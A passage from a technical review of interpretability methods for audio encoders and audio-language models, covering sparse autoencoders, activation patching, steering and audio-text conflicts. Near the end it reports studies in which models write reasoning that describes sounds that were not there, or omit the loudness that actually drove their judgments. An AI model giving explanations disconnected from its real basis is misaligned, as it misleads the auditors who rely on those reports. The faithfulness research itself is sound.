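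Enge and colleagues adopt a definition of sonification that requires the sound to reflect properties of the data systematically and reproducibly. In a saliency map, the data are the scores, so a sonification can meet this definition even when the scores are wrong.

### Whether sound is the better medium

Experiments on spoken digits give some support to explanations presented as sound and to those presented as pictures. In *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals*, Becker, Ackermann and colleagues (2018) collected 30,000 recordings of spoken digits, called AudioMNIST, and used layer-wise relevance propagation to explain several classifiers. For a network that identified the speaker's gender, the maps were brightest at low frequencies, which suggested that it relied on pitch. The researchers tested this by stretching or squeezing the frequency axis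 until each voice's pitch roughly matched the other gender's. Accuracy fell from 95.87% to 20.3%, which means the network usually gave the opposite answer.

That is a strong result for a visual explanation. Stretching the axis also moves the resonances of the vocal tract, so the test doesn't isolate pitch, but the map led to a correct prediction about the network's behaviour. The maps for digits were harder to interpret, and the researchers struggled to connect them with phonemes. In a later version of the work, Becker and colleagues introduced audible heat maps and reported a user study in which these were easier to interpret than visual ones. People can see at a glance that a map favours low frequencies, but they recognise a word far more easily by ear, so this finding is plausible for single words recorded in quiet offices.

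Familiarity with speech can also mislead listeners. Because of phonemic restoration, an auditor who knows that the model acted on "yes" might hear the whole word in an excerpt that kept only the vowel and a burst of noise. Participants in the Listen to Interpret and L-MAC studies also knew the predicted class before they rated the explanations. To reduce this risk, listeners can write down what they hear before they learn the model's answer or play the full recording. A spectrogram of the excerpt would also show gaps that listeners fill in.

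Sound also takes longer to review than pictures. Playing 1,000 five-second clips and their explanations once takes nearly three hours, and a listener can't compare two sounds side by side as easily as two pictures. The added time can be small for short clips. Zhang and Lim's participants took about 26 seconds per clip with the full set of explanations and 21 seconds with none. For a long phone call, an explanation that picks out a few seconds could save time, but if the caller says "yes" in those seconds, the auditor would still need to hear the question.

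## Features found inside audio encoders

Saliency maps and audio excerpts can show where in a recording a model found its evidence, but some evidence, such as breathy or quiet speech, can last for the whole recording. *From Black Box to Biomarker* (Plantinga, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that even when a map highlights a region, such as the pauses between words, it doesn't show whether the model used the length of the pauses, their number, or the sounds inside them. Some researchers have therefore examined models' internal activations instead of the input.

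Much of this work examines encoders because other systems often reuse them. Qwen2-Audio, an audio-language model, uses Whisper's encoder, so a finding about that encoder may also apply to a voice agent built on Qwen2-Audio.

Sadov found units that each respond to several things, even in the smallest version of Whisper. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction across many units.

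### How a sparse autoencoder works

In the earlier example, a unit in the bank's voice agent activates at 10 for sirens and 6 for hesitant speech. Suppose it activates at 0 for music, and a second unit activates at 0 for sirens, 8 for hesitant speech and 10 for music. Each unit responds to two kinds of sound, but the pair of activations points in a different direction for each kind: (10, 0) for sirens, (6, 8) for hesitant speech and (0, 10) for music.

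A sparse autoencoder tries to find these directions using only recorded activations. Its encoder scores an activation vector $x$ against every feature in a large dictionary. The top-k rule keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then rebuilds $x$ from the few features that remain, and training reduces the squared error:

$$z=\text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b),k\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b,\qquad L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$$

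Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ are learned weights and $b$ is a learned offset.

Suppose the encoder and decoder share a dictionary of three directions, (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), and that $b$ is zero and $k$ is 1. An activation of (6.3, 7.9) gets scores of 6.3, 10.1 and 7.9. The rule keeps only the second score, and the decoder returns 10.1 × (0.6, 0.8), or (6.06, 8.08). The loss is 0.24² + 0.18² = 0.09. The calculation shows that the second feature is active, but someone has to work out afterwards that it represents hesitant speech.

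### Features in Whisper and HuBERT

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on every encoder layer of Whisper and HuBERT, using about 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds. In the versions they studied most closely, the autoencoder represents the 768 activations in each 20 ms frame with about 50 active features from a dictionary of 6,144.

If the features reflect the model rather than randomness in training, a second autoencoder trained with a different random seed should find similar ones. Aparin and colleagues counted two features as a match if both were active in more than half of the frames where either was. For example, two features that are each active in 100 frames and share 60 of them don't match, because both are active in 60 of the 140 frames where either is, or 43%. The table shows the proportion of HuBERT features that had a match.

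| HuBERT layer | On speech | On everyday sounds | On music |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7% | 7% | 6% |
| 4 | 29% | 23% | 25% |
| 7 | 48% | 37% | 41% |
| 10 | 70% | 44% | 55% |
| 12 | 51% | 30% | 37% |

According to the paper's abstract, over 50% of features remain consistent across seeds, but among these layers that is true only of layers 10 and 12 on speech and layer 10 on music. The features also differ between models. On speech, at most 3% of HuBERT's features matched one of Whisper's. The features are therefore better understood as descriptions of one network than as basic components of sound.

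Aparin and colleagues used recordings of five people naming letters of the alphabet to test how well the features separate speech sounds. They removed features in order of how well each one distinguished the letter "A", retraining a classifier after each removal. Removing 19% of the features (1,152) almost erased "A", while recognition of the other vowels stayed stable until they had removed over 27%. They combine these figures in the abstract, writing that erasing a concept takes 19–27% of features, but 27% is the point where recognition of the other vowels begins to decline.

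The gap between the two figures is evidence of some separation, but 1,152 features is a lot for one vowel. Researchers can remove some concepts from text models by switching off tens of features. The number also depends on the classifier, because one with standard regularisation could no longer recognise the vowel after 160 to 400 removals. Yet one or two features were enough to recognise a vowel. An auditor who switched off the best "yes" feature in a voice agent might therefore see no change, because hundreds of others carry the same information.

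Aparin and colleagues also compared features with brain activity in 19 people listening to an audiobook. Using one electrode and about 1,000 features from each model, they found significant correlations for about 1% of Whisper's features and 1.5% of HuBERT's, after correcting for the number of tests. Many of these features respond to particular vowels. This is weak evidence that the models process speech as people do, because a feature and the brain can respond to the same vowel for different reasons.

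### Separating words from voice

An auditor would especially like to know whether a voice agent responded to the caller's words or to the way the caller spoke. Guta, Yang and colleagues (2026) say in *Disentangling Linguistic and Paralinguistic Information with Routed Sparse Autoencoders* that sparsity alone doesn't separate the two. They therefore divided the autoencoder's dictionary into two parts, trained one to recognise speech sounds and the other to recognise speakers, emotion and prosody (pitch and loudness), and penalised each part for containing the other's information.

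In one version, tested on audiobooks, the word part had a speech-sound error rate of 8.9% and identified the speaker in only 0.6% of recordings, close to chance for 251 speakers. The voice part identified the speaker in 99.8% of recordings but had a speech-sound error rate of 80%. Without the penalties, the word part also identified the speaker in 99.8% of recordings. When Guta and colleagues combined one speaker's word part with another's voice part, a separate classifier almost always recognised the first speaker's speech sounds and the second speaker's identity.

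The separation was much less complete on podcasts. The same kind of model still identified 32% of speakers from the word part. Its average recall for emotion was 60% with the word part and 68% with the voice part. A caller's hesitation could also leak into the word part. The method also imposes a division the researchers chose, so its success doesn't show that the original encoder separates words from voice.

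### Why accurate reconstruction isn't understanding

Developers often judge sparse autoencoders by how well they reconstruct activations. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) cites a normalised reconstruction error of 0.129 as evidence that the features preserve most of the "semantic variance". An error that low means the features preserve most of the variance, but it doesn't show what any feature means.

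Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Is Not Interpretable*, tested the connection between accuracy and meaning on seven audio encoders. Besides sparse autoencoders, they used transcoders, which have the same structure but use one layer's activations to predict the next layer's. The best transcoders explained 99.8% of the variance ($R^2 = 0.998$). Yet Whisper-S, one of the encoders, had no routes between layers that were tied to a single class of sound. Across all the layer pairs analyzed, the correlation between explained variance and single-meaning features was only 0.123, so prediction accuracy accounted for roughly 1.5% ($0.123^2$) of the variation in how cleanly the features separated classes.

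For example, suppose a layer represents a siren at strength 5 and hesitant speech at strength 3. One dictionary could have a feature for each, while another could have one feature for their sum, 8, and one for their difference, 2. Half of 8 + 2 is 5 and half of 8 − 2 is 3, so the second dictionary recovers the original strengths just as accurately. But both of its features mix sirens with hesitant speech, so neither has a meaning that an auditor could use.

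A transcoder might also predict the next layer's activations accurately by mostly copying its input, without capturing what the layer does. This is possible because each transformer layer adds its result to the activations it receives, so activations can be very similar from one layer to the next.

A transcoder can even predict correctly by a method that the model doesn't use. An example in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on interpretability, uses a toy model that computes the absolute value of each input number. When one input appears often in the training data, the transcoder learns a feature that detects that whole input and outputs the stored answer, a shortcut that the toy model doesn't have. In a bank's recordings, a hold message that appears in thousands of calls might produce a similar feature, which researchers could mistake for one that the voice agent uses.

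*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained autoencoders with versions in which some parts kept random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing a model's behaviour, while the trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. These scores come from language-model benchmarks, so they don't directly discredit any audio result, but they do mean that a coherent set of top clips is weak evidence unless a partly random autoencoder does clearly worse.

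Batra and colleagues found a similar problem when they corrupted the sound. The overall direction of Whisper-S's activations stayed stable, but the features a classifier relied on became inactive, and Whisper-S had the largest drop in classification score. The results were more encouraging for CLAP, which matches sounds with written descriptions. It concentrated the evidence for each label in about eight features on average, few enough for someone to listen to examples of each. Speech encoders, which matter more for voice agents, spread the evidence over larger sets of features with mixed meanings.

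### Naming a feature

Researchers usually name a feature in a text model by reading the passages that activate it most, but this is much slower with sound. Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025), in *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, studied MusicGen, which generates music as tokens of about 20 ms. A single token is too short to interpret alone, so they chose ten clips of about ten seconds for each feature. If only 1% of a dictionary's 65,536 features are active, listening to all their clips once takes about 18 hours, and the researchers trained many dictionaries.

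Labeling features automatically saves time but produces worse labels. Singh and colleagues had Gemini propose labels from the clips and compared these with tags from ordinary music classifiers. Eighty people chose the best label for each feature and rated their confidence in it, averaging 3.19 out of 5 for Gemini's labels and 3.96 for the classifiers' tags. But the classifiers have fixed vocabularies, so they can't name a pattern nobody anticipated.

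Speech features are even harder to name. Aparin and colleagues cut out the frames where a feature was active, joined them into two-second clips, and gave the clips to a captioning model. The model produced useful names such as "birds chirping" and "guitar playing", but it named a feature for the sound "ba" "a man is speaking", because it had been trained mainly on music and everyday sounds. Joining the frames probably made the names less accurate. If a feature responds to one vowel, its clip contains different people making the same sound in succession, which the captioner may describe as a conversation. Newer audio-language models may be better at this, but an auditor using this captioner could end up with hundreds of features named "a man is speaking" and no way to find the one that responds to "yes".

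Features can be labeled without captioning by comparing them with a transcript. Aparin and colleagues labeled a feature with a phoneme if that phoneme appeared in over half of the frames where the feature was active. The labels identified the correct phoneme in 92% of frames for Whisper and 89% for HuBERT. The test was lenient, because it counted a frame as correct if any active feature had the right label, and dozens of features can be active at once.

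Some features only make sense over a stretch of time longer than a single frame. For example, two features in HuBERT's eleventh layer mark the beginning and end of speech. The researchers recognised them by averaging one-second spectrograms centred on the frames where each feature was active. The energy lay to the right of the centre for the first feature and to the left for the second.

A feature may also be active at a different time from the part of the recording it responds to. In these encoders, each frame's activations can include information from earlier and later sound. Aparin and colleagues use this to explain features that correlated with brain activity at almost no delay. If a "hesitation" feature became active during the caller's "yes", it could be responding to the pause before the word.

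Neural audio codecs compress sound into the audio tokens that many speech models use. In *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for features in these codecs. Accent can extend over a whole recording, so they averaged each clip's activations first. For a codec called DAC, the F1 score of a classifier distinguishing American from British accents fell by 10 to 12 points when they kept only the list of active features, and by 3 to 5 points when they kept only the features' strengths, without recording which feature each belonged to. For another codec, SpeechTokenizer, the score fell by about 7 points with the list alone and by 24 to 29 points with the strengths alone. A list of active features would therefore miss much of the accent information in DAC.

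### Naming features by measurement

Another way to name features is to compare them with measurable properties of sound. Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* because they considered audio models too weak to name features reliably. They trained simple classifiers to predict pitch, loudness and timbre from the features of codecs and sound generators. Accuracy was 75–87% for pitch, with 66 possible answers, but only 17–63% for loudness and 17–46% for timbre, with 20 possible answers each. They then tracked these properties as DiffRhythm, a music generator, turned noise into a song over 32 steps. Pitch settled first, at around step 21, followed by timbre, and loudness was still changing at the end.

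Plantinga and colleagues used measurements to explain a Parkinson's disease detector they built on Whisper's encoder. They had recordings of 208 patients and 52 other people. Because the dataset was small, their dictionary had only 64 features and produced one set of scores for each clip of up to 30 seconds. Replacing the detector's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions lowered its F1 score by less than two points.

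The researchers compared the features with 33 properties of the speech and speakers. One feature correlated at 0.85 with spectral flux, a measure of how much the spectrum changes from frame to frame, and at −0.94 with the detector's output. This makes medical sense, because people with Parkinson's often articulate less distinctly. Spectral flux was also related to the size of the putamen, a brain region involved in movement. Another feature tracked whether the speaker was using French or English, but it correlated only weakly with the output.

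This is one of the more useful results from sparse autoencoders on audio, because it answers a question that a heat map can't. The evidence is still indirect, since the researchers didn't change the speech's flux or switch off the feature to see whether the diagnosis changed. Measured vocal properties also reached an F1 score of only 66% on their own, compared with 81% for the Whisper detector, so Whisper must supply something more, perhaps by finding the right moments to measure. Finally, a comparison with 33 properties can only name a feature after one of those 33.

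### Changing features to change the output

Steering provides more direct evidence that features matter. Whisper sometimes writes fluent text for recordings that contain no speech, which could lead a voice agent to act on words that nobody said. Aparin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict these false detections from Whisper's features, then shifted the 100 most predictive features in the opposite direction while Whisper ran.

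| Measure | No steering | Moderate steering | Strong steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False speech detections, Musan noise | 33% | 12% | 0% |
| False speech detections, FSD50K sounds | 26% | 9% | 1% |
| False speech detections, WHAM noise | 51% | 14% | 3% |
| Word error rate on real speech | 5.2% | 5.5% | 98.4% |

Moderate steering cut false detections by about 70% on average but slightly raised the word error rate, which was 5.1% for unmodified Whisper. Strong steering almost eliminated false detections but made Whisper useless for transcription.

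Some of the benefit came from the autoencoder rather than from steering. On the WHAM recordings, passing the activations through it without changing any features lowered false detections from 51% to 36%, according to the paper's appendix. The researchers counted false detections using Whisper's estimate of the probability that a clip contains no speech, so steering may partly have changed that estimate rather than the text Whisper produces.

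A follow-up by Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, also took Whisper's confidence in its text into account. It reduced the hallucination rate from 73% to 14% for Whisper small and from 87% to 27% for the larger large-v3. This is useful to developers, but it explains less because a classifier chose the features and nobody had to know what they meant.

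Steering codecs gives more mixed results. In a separate paper from their accent study, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to change the apparent age, gender and accent of speech by adjusting up to 30 features for each group of speakers. In all five codecs, steering made a classifier label female voices as male. Making young voices sound older was much less reliable, and in EnCodec the classifier rated them as younger at every steering strength. Changing random features had smaller effects in the one codec where the researchers tested this, which suggests that the selected features carry information about the speaker. But steering also generally increased word errors and lowered sound quality, so the features carry other information too.

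In MusicGen, steering brought the music closer to a feature's top clips for only 15–35% of the features tested. Singh and colleagues then asked ten listeners which of three versions matched an example of the intended sound. The listeners chose the steered version 66 times out of 100, and the unsteered and randomly steered versions 17 times each. This test used only the 50 features that had steered best, so it shows that some features have audible effects but not that most do.

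### Experiments on speech recognisers without a dictionary

Researchers can also study activations without training a sparse autoencoder. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on Whisper's encoder activations. The probes identified a speaker's gender with 95% accuracy and distinguished four accents with 97%. A voice agent built on this encoder could have access to information about a caller's accent, though a probe can't show whether the agent uses it.

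To study causes, the researchers used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They created 700 sentences in which an unexpected word sounds like a more likely one, such as "white lice" where a listener would expect "white rice". Whisper wrote the more likely word in 153 cases. Replacing activations in parts of the model with activations from white noise restored the spoken word in 136 of these cases. Patching the encoder restored it in 130. The researchers conclude that the encoder represents both sound and expectations about meaning. However, they tried many parts of the model, and some patches might have changed the word just by disrupting the network. Applying the same patches to words that Whisper had transcribed correctly would show how often that happens.

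Glazer and colleagues also reduced repeated text in Whisper large-v3's output by intervening on one of the decoder's 640 attention heads, the components that control what information the model combines. The intervention suppressed repetition by 78% in a test on 102 recordings that tended to cause it. This result is much more specific than a set of 100 unnamed features, and the researchers reached it without naming any features.

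Another method from Glazer and colleagues skips the encoder's final layers and passes an earlier layer's activations straight to the decoder. For a recording that began "Yes, I need repose", layer 26 of Whisper produced "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom". With Qwen2-Audio, the phrase "Kids are talking by the door" appeared at least once for 390 of 400 recordings, whatever the language. They think the phrase may come from a dataset of emotional speech that the model had memorised. The decoder was trained only on the final layer's output, so when given an earlier layer's activations, it could produce fluent text that had little to do with the recording.

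## Experiments on whether audio-language models use what they hear

An audio-language model may not use everything that a probe can find in its activations, and it can answer some questions about a recording without using the recording. Morais and colleagues cite earlier tests in which replacing the recordings with noise barely changed some models' scores. In the bank's case, the voice agent's activations could contain the caller's hesitation even if that hesitation didn't affect the decision to move the money. Researchers test for such an effect by changing the activations and checking whether the answer changes.

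### Swapping activations between a recording and silence

Chen, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, applied activation patching, which researchers had also used on Whisper, to five models from the DeSTA, Qwen and Voxtral families to find where sound and text meet. They asked about a speaker's gender, emotion or language, or about an animal. The gender prompt lists "male, female" as options and ends with "The speaker's gender is", so the next word is the answer. The method takes three runs:

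1. In the clean run, the model receives the recording, and the researchers save its activations.
2. In the silent run, the model receives the same prompt with silence of the same length.
3. In the patched run, the model receives silence again, but the researchers replace some of its activations with the saved ones.

They then calculate how much of the correct answer's lost probability the patch restores:

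$$\text{Recovery rate}=\frac{P_{\text{patched}}-P_{\text{silent}}}{P_{\text{clean}}-P_{\text{silent}}}$$

If the probability of "female" is 0.90 with the recording, 0.40 with silence and 0.75 after the patch, the recovery rate is (0.75 − 0.40)/(0.90 − 0.40), or 70%.

Chen and colleagues patched activations only at the positions of the prompt's words, not at those of the sound. If patching one layer restores the answer, the words' activations at that layer must already contain what the model needs from the recording. In the Qwen models, recovery stayed near zero through the early layers and rose sharply in roughly the final third of the network. In the DeSTA models, it rose gradually and levelled off after layer 15. In Voxtral, it peaked earlier for emotion and gender.

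When Chen and colleagues patched one word at a time, the last position had the largest effect. The method partly guarantees this, because the model computes its answer from the last position's activations in the last layer, so patching those activations must restore the answer completely. The option words sometimes had an effect in the middle layers, which is more informative. The researchers suggest that processing an option such as "male" leads the model to retrieve the relevant sound.

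*Causal Tracing* describes silence as neutral, but the classifiers that García-Peguinho and colleagues tested had learned responses to blank input, and audio-language models may have them too. Using silence also affects which clips are included, because Chen and colleagues left out clips that a model got wrong and clips that it got right when given silence instead. If a model always answered "male" when given silence, every recording of a man would be excluded. The study therefore shows where in the model sound affects the answer, but not how often it does. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns more generally that patching results vary with the prompts compared, the size of the patch and the measure of success.

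### Tone of voice that doesn't reach the answer

Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, tested how four models use tone of voice. In their main recordings, speakers said the same or nearly the same words as a question and a statement, or with different emotions. When a model mistakes a question for a statement, the tone may have been lost before it reached the language model, or the language model may have misinterpreted it or interpreted it correctly without using it.

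In most cases, probes could detect tone in the input to the language model. For the three models with Whisper-style encoders, probes distinguished questions from statements with 71–81% accuracy and identified emotions with 69–92% accuracy, which was 19 to 35 points higher than for encoders with random weights. Phi-4-multimodal, which has a different encoder, preserved the tone of questions, but on one emotion dataset, VESUS, probes did no better with its encoder than with one that had random weights.

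The researchers then applied each model's output layer to its intermediate activations, a technique called the logit lens, to see which answer those activations would produce. In eight of 11 combinations of model and dataset, the late layers distinguished the tones well, with an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.81.

To measure whether the answers reflected the tone, Peng and Nuchged compared recall with a transcript alone, with the recording, and with a transcript plus a written description of the tone. For example, if recall is 0.30 with the transcript, 0.50 with the recording and 0.80 with the description, the recording closes 0.20 of the 0.50 gap between the transcript and the description, or 40%.

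| Model | Question or statement | Emotion, CREMA-D | Emotion, VESUS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36% | 48% | 24% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 31% | 23% | 16% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 30% | 92% | 43% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0% | Left out, because the model had trained on it | 59% |

DeSTA2.5's activations separated questions from statements perfectly, yet the model answered "statement" for every clip. Peng and Nuchged call this complete underuse, but a badly placed threshold could produce the same result. Suppose the model's score for "question" is −1 on every question and −3 on every statement, and it answers "question" only when the score is above zero. The scores would separate the two kinds of clip perfectly, but the model would always answer "statement". Adding 2 to every score would make every answer correct.

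In one intervention, the researchers calculated the average difference between a model's activations for two tones of voice and added a multiple of it to the activations behind the answer. For Qwen2.5-Omni on CREMA-D, this raised the share of angry clips labelled "angry" from 36.6% to 100%. But a model that always answered "angry" would also score 100%, and the researchers report that adding a large multiple also changed the answers for some clips without the target tone. The experiment shows that these activations can control the answer, but not that the intervention made the model better at telling the tones apart.

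Peng and Nuchged also patched in activations from a real clip with the opposite tone, which avoids silence and artificial averages. On VESUS, all 16 average shifts went in the expected direction, and shifts towards and away from a tone were about the same size. This is better evidence that the models' answers depend on the activations that encode tone, although the shifts were small for Phi-4.

Experiments with sparse autoencoders gave a similar result. Adjusting 33 to 102 features, at most 0.5% of the dictionary, produced the target answer in 17 of 18 tests. Aparin and colleagues needed over a thousand features to erase a vowel, but it's generally easier to force an answer with a few features than to remove every feature that could support it. Some of the most influential features for emotion in Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 correlated with loudness, at 0.51 to 0.73 on CREMA-D.

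All four models are small, and their weights are public, which these experiments require. Outside researchers can't patch the activations of a commercial voice agent unless its developer gives them access. Peng and Nuchged also leave open whether speech-to-speech models underuse tone in the same way.

### When the recording and the text disagree

A voice agent often receives text, such as instructions or notes about the customer, along with a recording. If a note records that the caller has confirmed a transfer but the caller says "wait", the agent has to favour either the text or the speech. In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) created such conflicts by pairing a spoken sentence with a written version that changed one fact, such as "closed stations" to "open stations", and asked Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox to choose between the two facts.

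Qwen2-Audio followed the text about 70% of the time when the text came after the recording and about half the time when it came before. Ultravox followed the text 56% to 66% of the time across the two orders, favouring it in both.

To find the components responsible, Cho and colleagues estimated how much each attention head and neuron contributed when the model relied on text alone or on sound alone. They used a method based on Integrated Gradients because patching every component separately would take too long. They then kept the highest-ranked components and replaced the activations of all the others with those from a run with the opposite fact. To score above 0.8 for faithfulness, where 1 means matching the full model, Qwen2-Audio needed 20% of its components and Ultravox needed 10%.

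The circuits for sound were generally less faithful than equally large circuits for text, so sound processing seems to be spread over more components. A circuit containing a tenth or a fifth of a model is also far too large for an auditor to examine piece by piece.

In Qwen2-Audio, the text and sound circuits shared almost no components where the model processed the conflicting facts. They overlapped much more at the question and the answer, and the researchers could swap these later parts between the circuits with little loss of performance. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that the Qwen models combine sound and text late.

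Cho and colleagues next replaced the text circuit's activations with average values. Qwen2-Audio then followed the recording 82% of the time on the changed adjectives, up from 33%, and Ultravox 95% of the time on changed numbers, up from 18%. The information in the recording was therefore still available to the models. The researchers conclude that the text circuit suppresses the sound, but the same result would appear if the text outweighed it. Suppose the text adds 3 points to "open" and the recording adds 1 point to "closed". Removing the text's contribution makes "closed" win, although the text never reduced the recording's contribution. To demonstrate suppression, the researchers would have to show that the recording's contribution shrinks when the text is present.

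They also tried to correct the bias with back-patching, which copies the sound's activations from a late layer into an earlier one and runs the model again from there. Averaged over eight languages, this raised the share of answers that followed the recording from 30% to 46% in Qwen2-Audio and from 41% to 48% in Ultravox. The researchers' reference point is 50%, which represents equal reliance on both sources, but a model that guessed at random would also reach 50%. A bank would also want its agent to act on the caller's actual words, rather than follow a mistaken note half the time.

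Back-patching also puts the model in a state it never reaches in normal use, because early layers receive activations that only late layers produce. In *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026) found that the size of the activations grew 4.9-fold between early and late layers. They repeated Cho and colleagues' English test on Qwen2-Audio with newly synthesised speech. In 300 conflicts, back-patching corrected 14 wrong answers and made 12 correct ones wrong. The gain was 0.7 percentage points (confidence interval −2.7 to 4.0), compared with the roughly 10 points Cho and colleagues reported for English. Banerjee and colleagues think the method is sensitive to the exact layers and voices. That makes it hard to rely on as a repair or as evidence about how the model works.

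Banerjee and colleagues mainly studied text that misdescribed a speaker's voice, for example by calling a woman's voice male. On average, models followed the text 78% of the time. In Qwen2-Audio, a probe identified the speaker's gender perfectly from layer 13 of the encoder onward. Multiplying the sound's activations by up to five did not reduce the model's reliance on the text, and the largest increase ruined its accuracy on ordinary questions.

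Blocking the model's access to the false description worked better, but only for some connections. Blocking the link between the description and the position of the answer made almost no difference, because the false information had already spread to other words. When the model wrote freely and the researchers blocked access to the description in the middle layers throughout the answer, it repeated the false emotion in 37.5% of answers instead of 100%, and the false gender in 43.3%. It still used the description when there was no recording, so the block had not simply deleted the text. Judging by the confidence intervals, these tests had only about 20 to 30 answers per condition.

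The benefit seems to extend to multiple-choice questions, although Banerjee and colleagues say it appears only in free writing. In their multiple-choice tests, blocking every position after the description raised the share of answers that matched the voice from 0% to 53% for emotion and from 7% to 72% for gender, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions.

Pictures can override sound in a similar way. In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) replaced the soundtracks of videos with unrelated ones. Qwen2.5-Omni's captions scored 23% for describing the new sounds, compared with 60% for original soundtracks, while words decoded from its internal activations scored 61.4%. That comparison favors the activations, because researchers can decode a word at every sound position but only a few can go in the caption. Blocking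 access to the video in deeper layers also improved the descriptions of sound, which is stronger evidence that the pictures had overridden the sound.

### Attention heads and named features

A simple measure of whether a model is using a recording would help an auditor more than a large circuit. Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya (2026), in *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?*, looked for one in attention heads. For each head, they measured the share of attention that the last word of the prompt gave to the sound:

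$$a_{\ell,h}=\sum_{j\in\text{sound}}A_{\ell,h}[\text{last},j]$$

Here $A_{\ell,h}[\text{last},j]$ is the attention from the last word to position $j$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$. The researchers selected the 20 heads, out of the model's 1,024, in which this share correlated most strongly with correct answers. A combined score from these "audio-specialist" heads predicted whether an answer was right. It was also higher when replacing the recording with silence changed the answer.

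The name "audio-specialist" is somewhat misleading because the researchers ranked heads by the size of the correlation, whether positive or negative. A head that attends more to the sound when the model is wrong can therefore also qualify, though the score accounts for this by counting such heads negatively. Even so, part of the correlation could come from the questions, if easy questions draw more attention to the sound.

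The selected heads also helped improve the model. The researchers ran each question with the recording and with silence, took the difference in activations in the layers containing those heads, and added a multiple of that difference to the final activations. On MMAU, a benchmark of questions about speech, music and other sounds, Qwen2-Audio's accuracy rose from 49.20% to 57.25%. Choosing the layers using 20 random heads raised it by only 2.2 points, so the selection mattered. A second model, also built on Qwen, gained 4.9 points. These gains from amplifying the recording's effect suggest that the models ordinarily make too little use of the recording.

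Faisal, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D*, instead looked for features that people could name. They trained sparse autoencoders on three layers of Qwen2-Audio's language model and collected the clips that best represented each feature. They named the features from automatic descriptions of those clips, much as *AND* names units. Experts rated 50 of these names 4.29 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.13 for names of the model's original units.

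To choose clips for a feature, Faisal and colleagues multiplied its average activation by the share of the clip in which it was active. A feature active at strength 10 for a tenth of a clip scores 0.1 (an average of 1 times 0.1), while one active at strength 2 throughout scores 2. This method favors lasting sounds, such as rain or an angry voice, over brief events, such as a caller's "yes". They also named only the 5,000 features whose top clips were most alike, so the ratings don't describe the dictionary as a whole.

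Changing the named features moved 75% of "neutral" answers to "happy" and 47% of "happy" answers to "angry", while the same procedure on original units moved 13% and 4%. As with Peng and Nuchged's interventions, this shows that turning up a feature can produce an answer, but the model may have relied on something else when it answered normally.

### The models' written reasons

Many audio-language models can write out their reasoning before they answer. The written reasoning would be the easiest explanation for an auditor to use if the answer depends on the reasoning and the reasoning depends on the sound. In *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*, Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested both dependencies in Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni.

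To test the first link, they edited the reasoning and had the model answer again. Paraphrasing it almost never changed the answer. Cutting off the end, inserting mistakes or replacing words with meaningless filler changed the answer much more often, and larger edits had larger effects. The answers evidently depend on the content of the reasoning. But the last line of the reasoning often contains the answer, so a model that only copied that line could also change its answer when the line was removed.

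The second link was weaker. The researchers replaced recordings with silence and had a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how closely the new reasoning matched the original. On MMAU, Audio Flamingo 3 scored 3.65 with complete silence, not far below its 4.41 when only a fifth of the recording was missing. It often described sounds that weren't there. Qwen2.5-Omni more often reported that it could hear nothing, and its score on questions about animals fell to 2.35. These scores probably overstate how much the models invent, because two pieces of reasoning that restate the same question will look alike. The results also undermine the idea that silence is a neutral baseline, since Audio Flamingo 3 tends to invent sounds and Qwen2.5-Omni tends to report hearing nothing.

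Mousavi and colleagues also added a voice, no louder than the original recording, that repeated a wrong answer. Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy on animal sounds fell from about 75% to about 25%. In the bank's case, a television could have the same effect, and the agent might then cite the television's words as evidence in its written reasons.

A model's written explanation can also leave out the feature of the sound that changed its answer. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) studied models that judge speech quality, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one test, they gave the judges two copies of a recording that differed only in volume. All five judges that compared pairs favoured the copy that was 6 decibels louder, with an average preference of 57.8%. The explanations they checked from one of these judges, UniSRM, contained no words for loudness. Because only the volume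 differed, an explanation that cited one copy's natural intonation as the reason for choosing it would have described a difference that didn't exist.

Human listeners also preferred the louder copies. Huo and colleagues searched the explanations only for particular words, so they may have missed some that used a vague term such as "clarity" to refer to volume. Still, a reader couldn't have learned from these explanations that volume was affecting the judgments.

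### Why longer reasoning had made answers worse

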